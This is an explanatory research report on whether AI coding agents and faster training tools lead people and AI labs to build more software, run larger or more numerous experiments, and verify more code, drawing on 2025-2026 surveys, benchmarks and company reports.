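In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026, 32 percent of 1,719 respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This shows that some buying decisions have changed, but not how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked.

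In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 77 percent of the 13,338 respondents who made software in-house wrote small scripts, and 63 percent made internal tools for their team. Only 19 percent said they were replacing something from a paid vendor, so most of this software seems to add to what companies buy. Some of it probably replaces manual work or older scripts, and the survey does not show how much of it people would have written without AI.

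Lucid, a software company, said it looked at commercial tools for researching customer accounts, then built one, called Archie, using its own data. It said it had to pay for the AI, review the code and do security work, and was unsure how much maintenance the tool would need.

Free alternatives to commercial products are multiplying too. Malo and colleagues chose 12 products, including Photoshop, Notion and Grammarly, and found up to 575 open-source projects that did a similar job, a third of them created after February 2025. Yet the commercial products kept growing. Yearly installs of Postman, a tool for testing connections between programs, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026 through Homebrew, a service for installing software on Macs. Installs of Bruno, a free rival started before ChatGPT, rose from almost none to 75,820. In this case the free alternative seems to have enlarged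 the market more than it took customers away, although installs are not the same as paying users.

### Work that people rarely attempted before

Cheaper programming can also lead people to try things outside their usual range. In *Science*, Daniotti (2026) and three colleagues looked for this in more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and estimated that AI was writing 29 percent of Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. They then compared the same developers at different times and found that going from no AI use to that level was associated with 3.6 percent more commits and 2.7 percent more new combinations of libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts.

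New combinations of libraries suggest that developers were moving into unfamiliar kinds of work. The pattern held when Daniotti and colleagues counted only the 5,000 most common libraries, so AI inserting obscure ones does not fully explain it. The gains came almost entirely from experienced developers. The gains are small, but the data end before interactive agents became widespread, and errors in detecting AI-written code probably make the estimates too low.

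The Craft suite, a far more ambitious open-source project, set out to recreate 12 major commercial programs, including Photoshop, Word, Excel, AutoCAD and Pro Tools. According to Malo and colleagues, its contributors produced 2.6 million lines of Rust and nearly 31,000 tests in 12 days of public work in the autumn of 2026. At least 61 percent of the commits credited an AI. Unlike the team that translated Bun, Craft's contributors did not start from the original programs' code and tests.

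The programs cannot yet replace the products they imitate. In its own plans, the project classes nine of them as alpha versions and three as even earlier, and rates the median program as 50 percent ready for real work. More than 2,000 outsiders have reported problems or asked for changes, which shows interest. The 4.1 million downloads are harder to interpret because they include automatic updates. The second half of the work may take longer than the 12 days spent on the first, because it includes the rare cases and compatibility problems that commercial developers have spent decades fixing.

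Formal verification is a clearer case of work that used to be too expensive. It means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, with another program checking every step of the proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. That much effort made the method impractical for most software. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

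The proofs apply only to 239 small test programs, each of which runs part of a library, and only to inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that each test program will finish without crashing or misusing memory in a simplified model of a particular processor and of Linux, but not that the library gives the right answer. Because the project was a demonstration by an AI company, it shows that such work has become feasible but not that the libraries' users would pay for it.

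There are still reasons to expect demand for verification. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argued that people would verify much more software once verification became cheap. He added that AI-written code increases the need, because he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Proofs suit AI well, since the checker rejects any invalid step and the AI can try again. If this works for ordinary programs, it could relieve the shortage of human reviewers that seems to be holding back releases. Anthropic gives a different reason for the work, which is that AI has made bugs easy to find and exploit. Some of the new demand for proofs therefore comes from a danger that AI has increased, rather than from people who always wanted proofs and can now afford them.

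## Do faster training tools shorten machine learning experiments or enlarge them?

When a training run has a fixed target, faster tools make it much shorter. But AI developers have made their largest runs both bigger and longer, even as their software improved.

Better software can raise utilisation, the share of a cluster's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips fall short of the peak largely because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose a run takes 60 days at 30 percent utilisation, and better software raises utilisation to 45 percent. With the same cluster, the lab can now finish the run in 40 days, or train for 60 days and do 1.5 times as much useful computation.

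The computation needed to train a standard language model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the amount of text. If a lab can use 1.5 times as much computation and increases the parameters and text equally, each can grow by a factor of only √1.5, or about 22 percent.

| Use of the gain | Duration | Computation | Model size and data, each |
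|---|---|---|---|
| Same run, sooner | 40 days | × 1 | × 1 |
| Half the gain each way | 49 days | × 1.22 | × 1.11 |
| Larger run | 60 days | × 1.5 | × 1.22 |

The lab could also keep the original run at 60 days and give a third of its chips to other experiments.

### Runs with a fixed target

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The run ends when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to 3.28. Because the target and the chips stay the same, improvements can only shorten the run.

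The NanoGPT speedrun began with code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes to run. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In May 2026 djdumpling (2026) and two classmates at Yale submitted a record of 81.2 seconds, bringing the total speedup to about 33-fold. Progress was uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts that the record reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

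Much of the gain came from existing techniques and tools. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from and found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun by 1.6. Switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming one part of the model, gave a 30 percent speedup by itself. Another record came from little more than installing a newer version of PyTorch, the library the code runs on.

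The NanoGPT speedrun shows that better tools can make a training run far shorter, at least for a small model. It doesn't show that researchers would choose a shorter run, because the contest ranks entrants by how fast they reach a set loss. One track of the NanoGPT "slowrun", a related contest by qlabs-eng, instead gives entrants two hours on eight H100 chips and ranks them by the loss they reach. There, a tool that doubles training speed would let the model learn more in the same two hours.

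Even in the speedrun, a shorter run doesn't mean less computing in total. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how AI agents used about 14,000 chip-hours over two weeks to lower the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Karpathy's original run took 6 chip-hours, so the search for this 2 percent improvement used as much chip time as more than 2,000 of those runs.

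### MLPerf and its growing tasks

MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, measures how long it takes to train standard models to a target level of quality. One model in the June 2025 round was Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. NVIDIA reported that 512 of its older Hopper chips reached the target in 269 minutes and 512 of its newer Blackwell chips reached it in 121 minutes, 2.2 times as fast. The company credited both the new chips and its software, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better software.

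Each task has a fixed goal, but MLCommons changes the set of tasks as the industry changes. In 2025, Genkina called the Llama task the latest and most demanding of the benchmarks in *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* (IEEE Spectrum). A year later, MLCommons added a task that uses a model with 671 billion parameters. According to Digital Applied (2026), this was the benchmark's first "mixture-of-experts" language model of that size, and nearly every major model of 2025 and 2026 uses that architecture.

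When a task gets bigger, the best training time can rise even though the computers are faster. If Blackwell is 2.2 times as fast as Hopper but a new task needs three times as much computation, the new chips would take 36 percent longer on the new task than the old chips took on the old one. Someone who followed only the best time on the hardest task would conclude that training had slowed down.

Parameter counts overstate this change, though. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, so the 671-billion-parameter task does not necessarily require more computation than the Llama task. Entrants can also change the training time by using more or fewer chips. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports runs on as many as 8,192 chips in the 2026 round, sixteen times as many as in the comparison above.

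MLPerf is better evidence of what the industry considers a realistic task than of why tasks grow. MLCommons picks larger models because companies are already training them. Explaining why companies train larger models requires data from their own training runs.

### What made the largest runs larger

The computation used to train notable AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to *Data on AI Models* by the research group Epoch AI, last updated in September 2025. The group attributes most of this growth to higher spending and some to better hardware.

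For the largest training runs since 2018, Epoch AI also attributes about 40 percent of the growth in computing power, measured on a logarithmic scale, to more chips, a third to longer training, and roughly a quarter to faster chips. If the total grew about fourfold a year, that third means runs became roughly one and a half times as long each year. Companies used faster chips and bigger clusters for larger runs rather than to finish sooner, and they lengthened the runs as well.

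Utilisation contributed little to the growth in computation. In Epoch AI's estimates, which covered only 22 models, it rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2). That would account for about 7 percent of the growth, and 12 percent at most. Epoch AI considered the effect so small and uncertain that it left utilisation out of the main breakdown. Nearly all of the growth would therefore have happened without better utilisation, unless higher efficiency itself led companies to spend more.

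Better software also reduces the computation needed for a given result, a gain these figures don't include. METR cites two estimates of this gain for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and both are about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Parker Whitfill, who made one of them, finds that training the model on the same hardware has become 707 times as fast. Developers of leading models used the gain to train much larger models rather than to train another GPT-2 in less time.

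A simple model helps to explain why faster software need not shorten such runs. Epoch AI considers a lab that wants to do as much computation as possible by a fixed date, while the computing power it can buy grows exponentially at a rate g. If the lab starts L years before the date T and uses the same chips throughout, then

total computation ∝ e^(g(T − L)) × L.

Starting a run earlier gives it more time but less powerful chips. The two effects balance when the run's length, L, equals 1/g. If only the price of hardware improved, g would be 0.281 and the best run would last about three and a half years. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.31 for g, which also includes growing budgets, lowers this to about nine months.

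If a new tool makes all training 1.5 times as fast, a run of any length does 1.5 times as much computation. The best length stays the same, so the whole gain goes into scale. If software keeps improving every year and the lab can't switch to the better version partway through a run, the lab has another reason to delay starting a run, which can make the best run shorter. An efficiency gain of 1.65-fold a year would raise g to about 1.81 and shorten the best run to between six and seven months.

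Real labs don't follow this model closely, because they also want to sell a product soon and a failed nine-month run is expensive. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that outsiders estimate the biggest runs last three to four months, so the model's nine months is better read as an upper limit on sensible runs. This limit also affects the trend in total computation, which Epoch AI warns may grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

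Some people expect developers to reinvest every efficiency gain. In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that demand for computation used to level off once users had what they needed, but that reasoning models keep improving the more computation they use. Their argument is close to Gustafson's, that people with faster computers solve bigger problems. They are also making a forecast, and they assume the improvements will stay valuable enough for someone to keep paying for them.

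Their figures for ordinary computing suggest reinvestment was already large. From 2010 to 2018, the world's data centres increased their computation by 550 percent but their electricity use by only about 6 percent, so the energy per unit of computation fell by about 84 percent. If this saving had caused all the extra computation, the rebound would have been about 107 percent, just above the 100 percent threshold for backfire. But people would have watched more video and used more cloud services anyway, so the true rebound was probably lower.

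### FlashAttention and longer inputs

FlashAttention, a widely used program for training and running language models, offers the same choice on a smaller scale. It speeds up attention, the operation that relates each token (a word or part of a word) in a model's input to the others. The obvious method writes out a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The table has 4 million entries for an input of 2,000 tokens and a trillion for an input of a million. At two bytes each, a trillion entries take up 2 terabytes, and a model needs many such tables.

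FlashAttention, first released in 2022, works through the table in small blocks inside the chip's fastest memory and never stores the whole table. The result is the same, but the chip spends much less time moving data. The memory needed also grows in proportion to the length of the input instead of its square. A developer can use this to train the same model faster or to give it a longer context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

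Developers have used faster training tools both to shorten experiments and to enlarge them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where the target is fixed, adopting the third version of FlashAttention cut training time and set one of the records. Commercial models, by contrast, have gained much longer context windows. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens in 2020, while Epoch AI puts the current limit for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at about a million.

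Most of the roughly 500-fold growth in context windows came after FlashAttention, so the timing is consistent with a causal link. But the speedup alone could not explain growth that large. FlashAttention still computes every entry in the attention table, so doubling the input quadruples the work, and a fourfold speedup would allow an input only twice as long in the same time. The memory saving is a more plausible cause, because without it the longest inputs would not have fit on the chips.

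Even then, FlashAttention would have been one necessary step among several. Over the same years, companies bought more chips with more memory, learned to split a long input across many chips, and had customers who wanted models to read whole books and large programs. Demand for longer inputs may also be part of the reason people wrote faster attention programs. Comparing models trained on equal budgets with and without FlashAttention would test its effect much better than comparing dates.

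People also may not use all of a longer context limit. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, condenses its context by default before it reaches 272,000 tokens, which keeps costs down. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may be betting that million-token inputs are often unnecessary.

### How larger runs can bring results sooner

A lab can make faster progress without shortening any run. If the computation in its largest runs grows 4.4-fold a year, a one-off 1.5-fold increase from a faster tool lets it reach any given scale about 3.3 months earlier. In the example at the start of this section, the run would still take 60 days, so a comparison of run lengths would show no gain, but the lab would get the larger model three months earlier.

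Larger experiments can also reveal ideas that small ones miss. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models. The design might improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 arithmetic operations, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A lab that could afford only the small run might drop the idea. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues which found that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer, the architecture of most language models.

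The benefit of a single tool is modest here. Davidson's two runs differ 100,000-fold, and a factor of 1.5 accounts for less than 4 percent of that difference on a logarithmic scale. Bigger budgets have done far more than better utilisation to make large experiments possible. Faster tools may change how many experiments a team runs more than they change the size of any one run.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

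The best public record of results from large training runs is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki argues that progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates.

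OpenAI reported loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token in a test text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the correct token, finds the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ).

If a model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to two correct tokens, the logarithms are −0.69 and −2.08, so its log-perplexity is 1.39. A perfect model would score zero.

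In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed test results for 13 models on behalf of METR. OpenAI had tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the models' log-perplexity, meeting in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and at a rate of about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and at a rate of 17 percent a year in the second.

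The steeper line covers only about nine months and a few models, so the factor of seven is rough. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists other reasons for caution. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period, and the figures may not fully correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, though thezvi doubts this.

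Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, although OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time. thezvi attributes nearly all of the improvement to later stages of training and to models that reason before they answer. Kaplan, who published a similar curve for Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

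Although loss has dropped recently, two broad indices of model capability have stayed on their earlier trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain this, METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Even if the drop is as large as it looks, it is weak evidence about the effect of tools. OpenAI plotted loss against the date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training computation. Without that chart, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better use of the same computation. A run could be larger because it had more chips, trained for longer or used its chips more fully.

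Better data could also explain the gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved efficiency 12.0-fold, while newer model designs and training methods improved it 3.7-fold. Their runs were tiny by commercial standards and they scored the models on fairly easy questions, so the ratio may be different at OpenAI. People also need software pipelines to collect and filter the text, which makes it even harder to tell how much of the gain came from tools.

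gw offers a simpler explanation for the timing. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. By then it also had much more computing power than its previous runs had used. The flat stretch fits this account. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a large scale-up, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing. gw calls this account the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim that it is certainly true. If it is right, much of the sudden improvement in 2026 came from work that researchers had done earlier, with the tools they had then.

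## Do researchers with faster tools run more experiments and build more complex pipelines?

Researchers at the leading AI companies run more experiments than they did before coding agents, but their employers have also bought far more chips. There is less evidence on whether researchers build more complex pipelines, and the least on whether whole projects finish sooner.

A research project usually involves many training runs, as well as preparing data, comparing results and writing a paper. Even if a faster tool doesn't shorten each run, it can change the project, because researchers may decide to do more runs.

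### What goes into a machine learning paper

Experiments per paper are hard to count, because one row in a table of results can stand for hundreds of runs. *Why Did You Not Compare With That?* (2022) used a narrower measure, the number of baselines, which are existing methods that researchers compare with their own. In a collection of papers from 1980 to 2015, those from 2011 onwards had more baselines on average than the earlier ones. This increase came well before AI tools could write research code.

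Researchers also report using much more powerful hardware. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, searched 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing for the chips that authors said they used. The median paper's hardware had a peak speed of about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, nearly 14 times as fast. The 2025 figure equals four Nvidia A100 chips, so the typical team was still using a single machine. Much of the increase came from newer chips.

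This measure is the peak speed of the largest set of chips in each paper, not the computation the team used. A team that ran ten times as many experiments on the same machine would show no change. The share of papers with enough detail to include also rose from about 15 to 49 percent, so the two medians come from different selections of papers.

The number of chips per project has been steadier. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied papers on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks. About half or more of the projects each year from 2022 to 2024 used one to four chips. They also surveyed 229 first authors and compared their answers with the published paper in 140 cases. In 46 percent of these, the author had used more chips than the paper reported. Some of the extra chips had run experiments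 that the team left out of the final version, so published papers understate how much experimenting researchers do.

The same survey found a median project length of 123 days and a mean of 161. Hao and colleagues asked only once, so their data cannot show whether projects are getting shorter. Testing that would require repeating the question over several years and recording how much each project set out to do.

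Labour per paper seems to have gone up. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) reports that the average number of authors per paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. The average reference list grew from about 11 entries to 61 in 2022, then fell to 55 in 2024. Part of the rise in authors reflects looser rules about who counts as one. But programming became far cheaper over those decades without leading to papers by fewer people.

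*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that the median paper at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, grew from 12 pages in 2017 to 20 in 2026. Machine learning conferences limit the length of the main text, so extra results go into appendices. *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences* (2021) described an "arms race" in which authors write ever more comprehensive papers by filling the appendix, and reviewers then ask for more. It added that most reviewers tend not to read the appendix, so some of the extra experiments may do little except make a paper look thorough.

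Researchers can also use the time they save to write more papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that ICLR, another leading conference, reviewed 4,833 papers for 2023, 18,791 for 2026 and 40,458 for 2027. The paper mentions easier writing with AI as a common explanation for the latest jump, but its data cannot test this, and a growing field would produce more papers anyway. ICLR limited each author to twenty submissions for 2027.

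### What Anthropic's staff said about time and output

Surveys of people who use the tools come closer to showing what they do with the gain. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). For each kind of task, such as debugging or testing, the survey asked how Claude had changed their time spent and output volume, on a scale from "significant decrease" to "significant increase". For almost every kind of task, people reported spending slightly less time on average and producing considerably more. An engineer might, for example, fix many more bugs while spending only a little less of the week on debugging.

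The survey's wording makes it hard to tell how much of the gain went to saving time and how much to producing more. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks about time spent "on the task", but the company interprets the answers as time spent on a whole category of tasks. Someone who fixed each bug in half the time and fixed twice as many could reasonably have answered either "significant decrease" or "no change". The questionnaire's examples of output volume also include plots made "per unit of time", a rate that would rise even if the person made the same number of plots in less time.

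Staff estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Since they used Claude in about 59 percent of their work, the extra tasks made up roughly a sixth of everything they did.

The 27 percent figure is imprecise. The questionnaire offered five bands, from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the bands, the true average could be from 17 to 37 percent, and people who did no such work would still have been counted as 10 percent. The question also asked people to imagine what they and their colleagues would have done without Claude, which nobody can check.

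The respondents also had reasons to exaggerate, since they worked for the company that makes Claude and their names were on their answers. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to reply. Anthropic acknowledges these problems and says it can't tell where the saved time went. People may have spent it on more engineering, other work, checking Claude's output or activities outside work. So the survey supports the claim that output grew more than time fell, but not a precise split between scope and speed.

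Some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude. Many of them had to clean up its code or work out what it did. Others took longer because they did more work, either by persisting with problems they would previously have abandoned or by testing more thoroughly.

Anthropic also classified its staff's Claude Code sessions and found that the pretraining team used 55 percent of theirs to build new features. Much of that work was running extra experiments. This is direct evidence that a faster tool led researchers to experiment more, though Anthropic did not report how many experiments they added.

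### More experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose during 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Use of Codex rose over the same period. In a separate report, OpenAI found that the median user in its research department generated 56 times as much text and code with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025.

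OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew a lot during this period, so researchers could have run more experiments even without better agents. It gives no absolute numbers and does not adjust for the added computing power. A count of experiments also does not measure their size. If agents made it easy to launch hundreds of tiny tests, the average would jump even if researchers used no more computation. The figure therefore shows that researchers are running more experiments, but not how much of the increase came from faster tools.

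Anthropic's later figures also show large gains in output. In March 2026, it polled 130 people on its research teams. *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless of AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew of research in which developers overestimated their gains.

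Anthropic describes an "explosion" of ideas, tools and simulations, far more than it has the capacity to pursue. People have also become the bottleneck in reviewing code. Both are consistent with the company using much of its fourfold increase in output to attempt more, rather than to finish the same kinds of projects in a quarter of the time. However, Anthropic says its staff are also moving faster.

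### Experiments that run overnight

Agents can now run a series of experiments unsupervised. The best-known example is autoresearch, released in 2026 by Karpathy, whose code started the NanoGPT speedrun. A person writes instructions in plain English. The agent then changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. Garry's List puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

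Most of the agent's experiments fail. In one series on a single chip, it kept 15 of 83 changes, and on a machine with eight H100 chips it kept 29 of 276, according to VibeCodeHQ. In another two-day search, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found around 20 improvements, according to Data Science Dojo. A person who had to write and start each experiment by hand would probably never have tried 700 for a 3 percent success rate. The demand for these experiments was latent until each one needed almost no human time.

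The improvements carried over to longer training. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that with all of them combined, Karpathy's nanochat program took 1.80 hours to match GPT-2 on eight H100 chips, 11 percent less than the 2.02 hours it needed before. But an idea that helps in a two-hour run may not help a commercial model that takes months to train.

Some gains from one session also failed to appear in the next. An agent that tests hundreds of changes on the same data will keep some that only looked good by chance. If none of 700 changes had any effect and each had a 1 percent chance of passing by luck, about seven would pass. The usual remedy is to repeat the promising trials or test those changes on new data, which adds more experiments.

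In a more ambitious project, Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, with computation costing about $18,000. They designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

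Small experiments can therefore only partly replace large ones, and they also use computation. If each of the 700 nanochat trials took five minutes on one chip, the search used about 58 chip-hours. Each later run saves about 1.8 chip-hours, so the search saves computation overall only if someone trains the model at least 33 times.

### Pipelines

Much of the code in machine learning has little to do with the model. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google described how this code grows hard to manage. A team that adopts a general-purpose package has to write "glue code" to get data into it and results out. They estimated that a mature system might be at least 95 percent glue code and at most 5 percent machine learning code.

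Data preparation grows in a similar way. A team adds a new source of data, then a step to combine it with the old ones, then another to correct the result. Each addition is sensible by itself, but eventually the team has what Sculley and colleagues called a "pipeline jungle", a tangle of steps and intermediate files that is hard to test. Experiments also leave code behind, because the quickest way to try an idea is often to add an optional branch to the existing program, and teams rarely remove the branches that failed.

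Faster coding could make this worse, because it makes each addition easier to write without necessarily making the whole pipeline easier to maintain. But it also makes pipelines easier to rebuild. Sculley and colleagues thought that the best way out of a pipeline jungle was often to scrap it and start again, which they described as a major investment. Rewriting Bun took 11 days in 2026, so rebuilding a pipeline may now be practical too, provided that the team can check whether the new version gives the same results.

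Recent evidence shows agents doing more of the work around experiments. In January 2026, most of what agents produced for OpenAI's researchers was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with a notable increase in technical help and monitoring of training runs. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

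Agents can also find hard-to-locate faults in complex systems. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and took about two hours to trace the crashes to an obscure debugging option. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

These reports don't measure whether pipelines became more complex. If agents handle the repairs, researchers can tolerate a pipeline that would once have been too troublesome to run, and it may grow without anyone complaining. Fewer requests for help could also mean that the agents simplified the system. A study by He and colleagues found that code became more complex in projects that adopted Cursor, but it covered open-source software in general. A similar study of research code would have to follow the same pipelines before and after their teams adopted agents.

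### How economics papers got slower

Academic economics offers a longer record of what can happen when analysis gets cheaper. Between about 1970 and the end of the century, computers reduced the cost of a statistical analysis to almost nothing. *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process* (Ellison, 2002) found that leading journals typically accepted a paper six to nine months after submission at the start of that period and about two years after submission by the end, largely because they demanded more extensive revisions. Papers also grew much longer.

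Ellison found that possible causes such as more complex papers and a larger profession explained little of the slowdown. In a companion paper, *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing*, he proposed that standards had drifted. His model separates the importance of a paper's main idea from everything that authors can improve by revising, such as extra checks, extensions and clearer writing.

Researchers learn what journals expect from the treatment their own papers get. Suppose most researchers think their work is slightly better than it is. When a journal demands heavy revisions, they conclude that its standards for polish must be higher than they thought, and they apply those standards when they review other people's papers. The people whose papers they review then draw the same conclusion. Standards can rise this way for decades without anyone deciding to raise them.

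In machine learning, reviewers can always ask for more ablations and baselines. *AblationBench* (2025) used ICLR reviews from 2023 to 2025 to collect requests for missing ablations. Landau and Kiryati (2019), in *Dataset Growth in Medical Image Analysis Research*, argued that no objective rule determines how much data a study needs, so reviewers implicitly set the standard. They hypothesised that reviewers required ever larger datasets.

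Easier experiments could speed up this drift, since an author who can run an ablation overnight has no good reason to refuse a request for one. But Ellison's model can explain the slowdown without cheaper computing, so the history of economics doesn't establish that computing caused it. Publishing in economics did come to take more than twice as long even as analysis became much easier.

There is some sign of a similar change at ICLR. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the share of papers with an average rating of at least 6, which is just above the acceptance threshold, fell from 21 to 13 percent between 2023 and 2025. Reviewers may have become harsher, or more of the new papers may have been mediocre. The share of low ratings hardly changed, which is slight evidence against harsher reviewing.

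Higher standards would also delay papers differently in machine learning. ICLR and similar conferences work to fixed deadlines and decide within months, so they cannot keep a paper in revision for two years. Authors would instead do more work before submitting, or resubmit a rejected paper to the next conference. The time from submission to decision would not include either delay.

### When chips run short

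More code leads to more experiments only if chips are available to run them. Suppose a researcher takes a day to write an experiment that then runs for two days on the team's only machine. If the researcher writes each experiment while the previous one is running, the machine is always busy, and a tool that makes coding instantaneous adds no experiments. But if the researcher needs each result before writing the next experiment, the tool shortens the cycle from three days to two, so the team can run 50 percent more experiments.

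AI companies already spend most of their research computing budget on work other than the final training of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, in later periods. The rest, about $4.5 billion at OpenAI, went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

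These are shares of spending, not computation. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle while people fix bugs or wait to start the next job. Agents that start jobs promptly and catch failures early could run more experiments on the same chips, but only until they have used up the idle time.

Computing budgets have also grown quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of this money goes to serving customers, but growth on this scale could explain a large rise in experiments even without faster tools. Even so, demand for AI chips exceeds supply.

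An unplanned test at OpenAI suggests that researchers had other experiments waiting for computing power. On August 7, 2026, the company tightened security for its Astra models, which made them harder to experiment on. In the following week, computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI concluded that computing power will naturally shift to other research when new controls restrict one use of it. If researchers had already had enough chips for all their experiments, more of the freed capacity would probably have stayed idle.

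Agents also need chips, so using them to write more experiments leaves less computing power to run experiments. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year.

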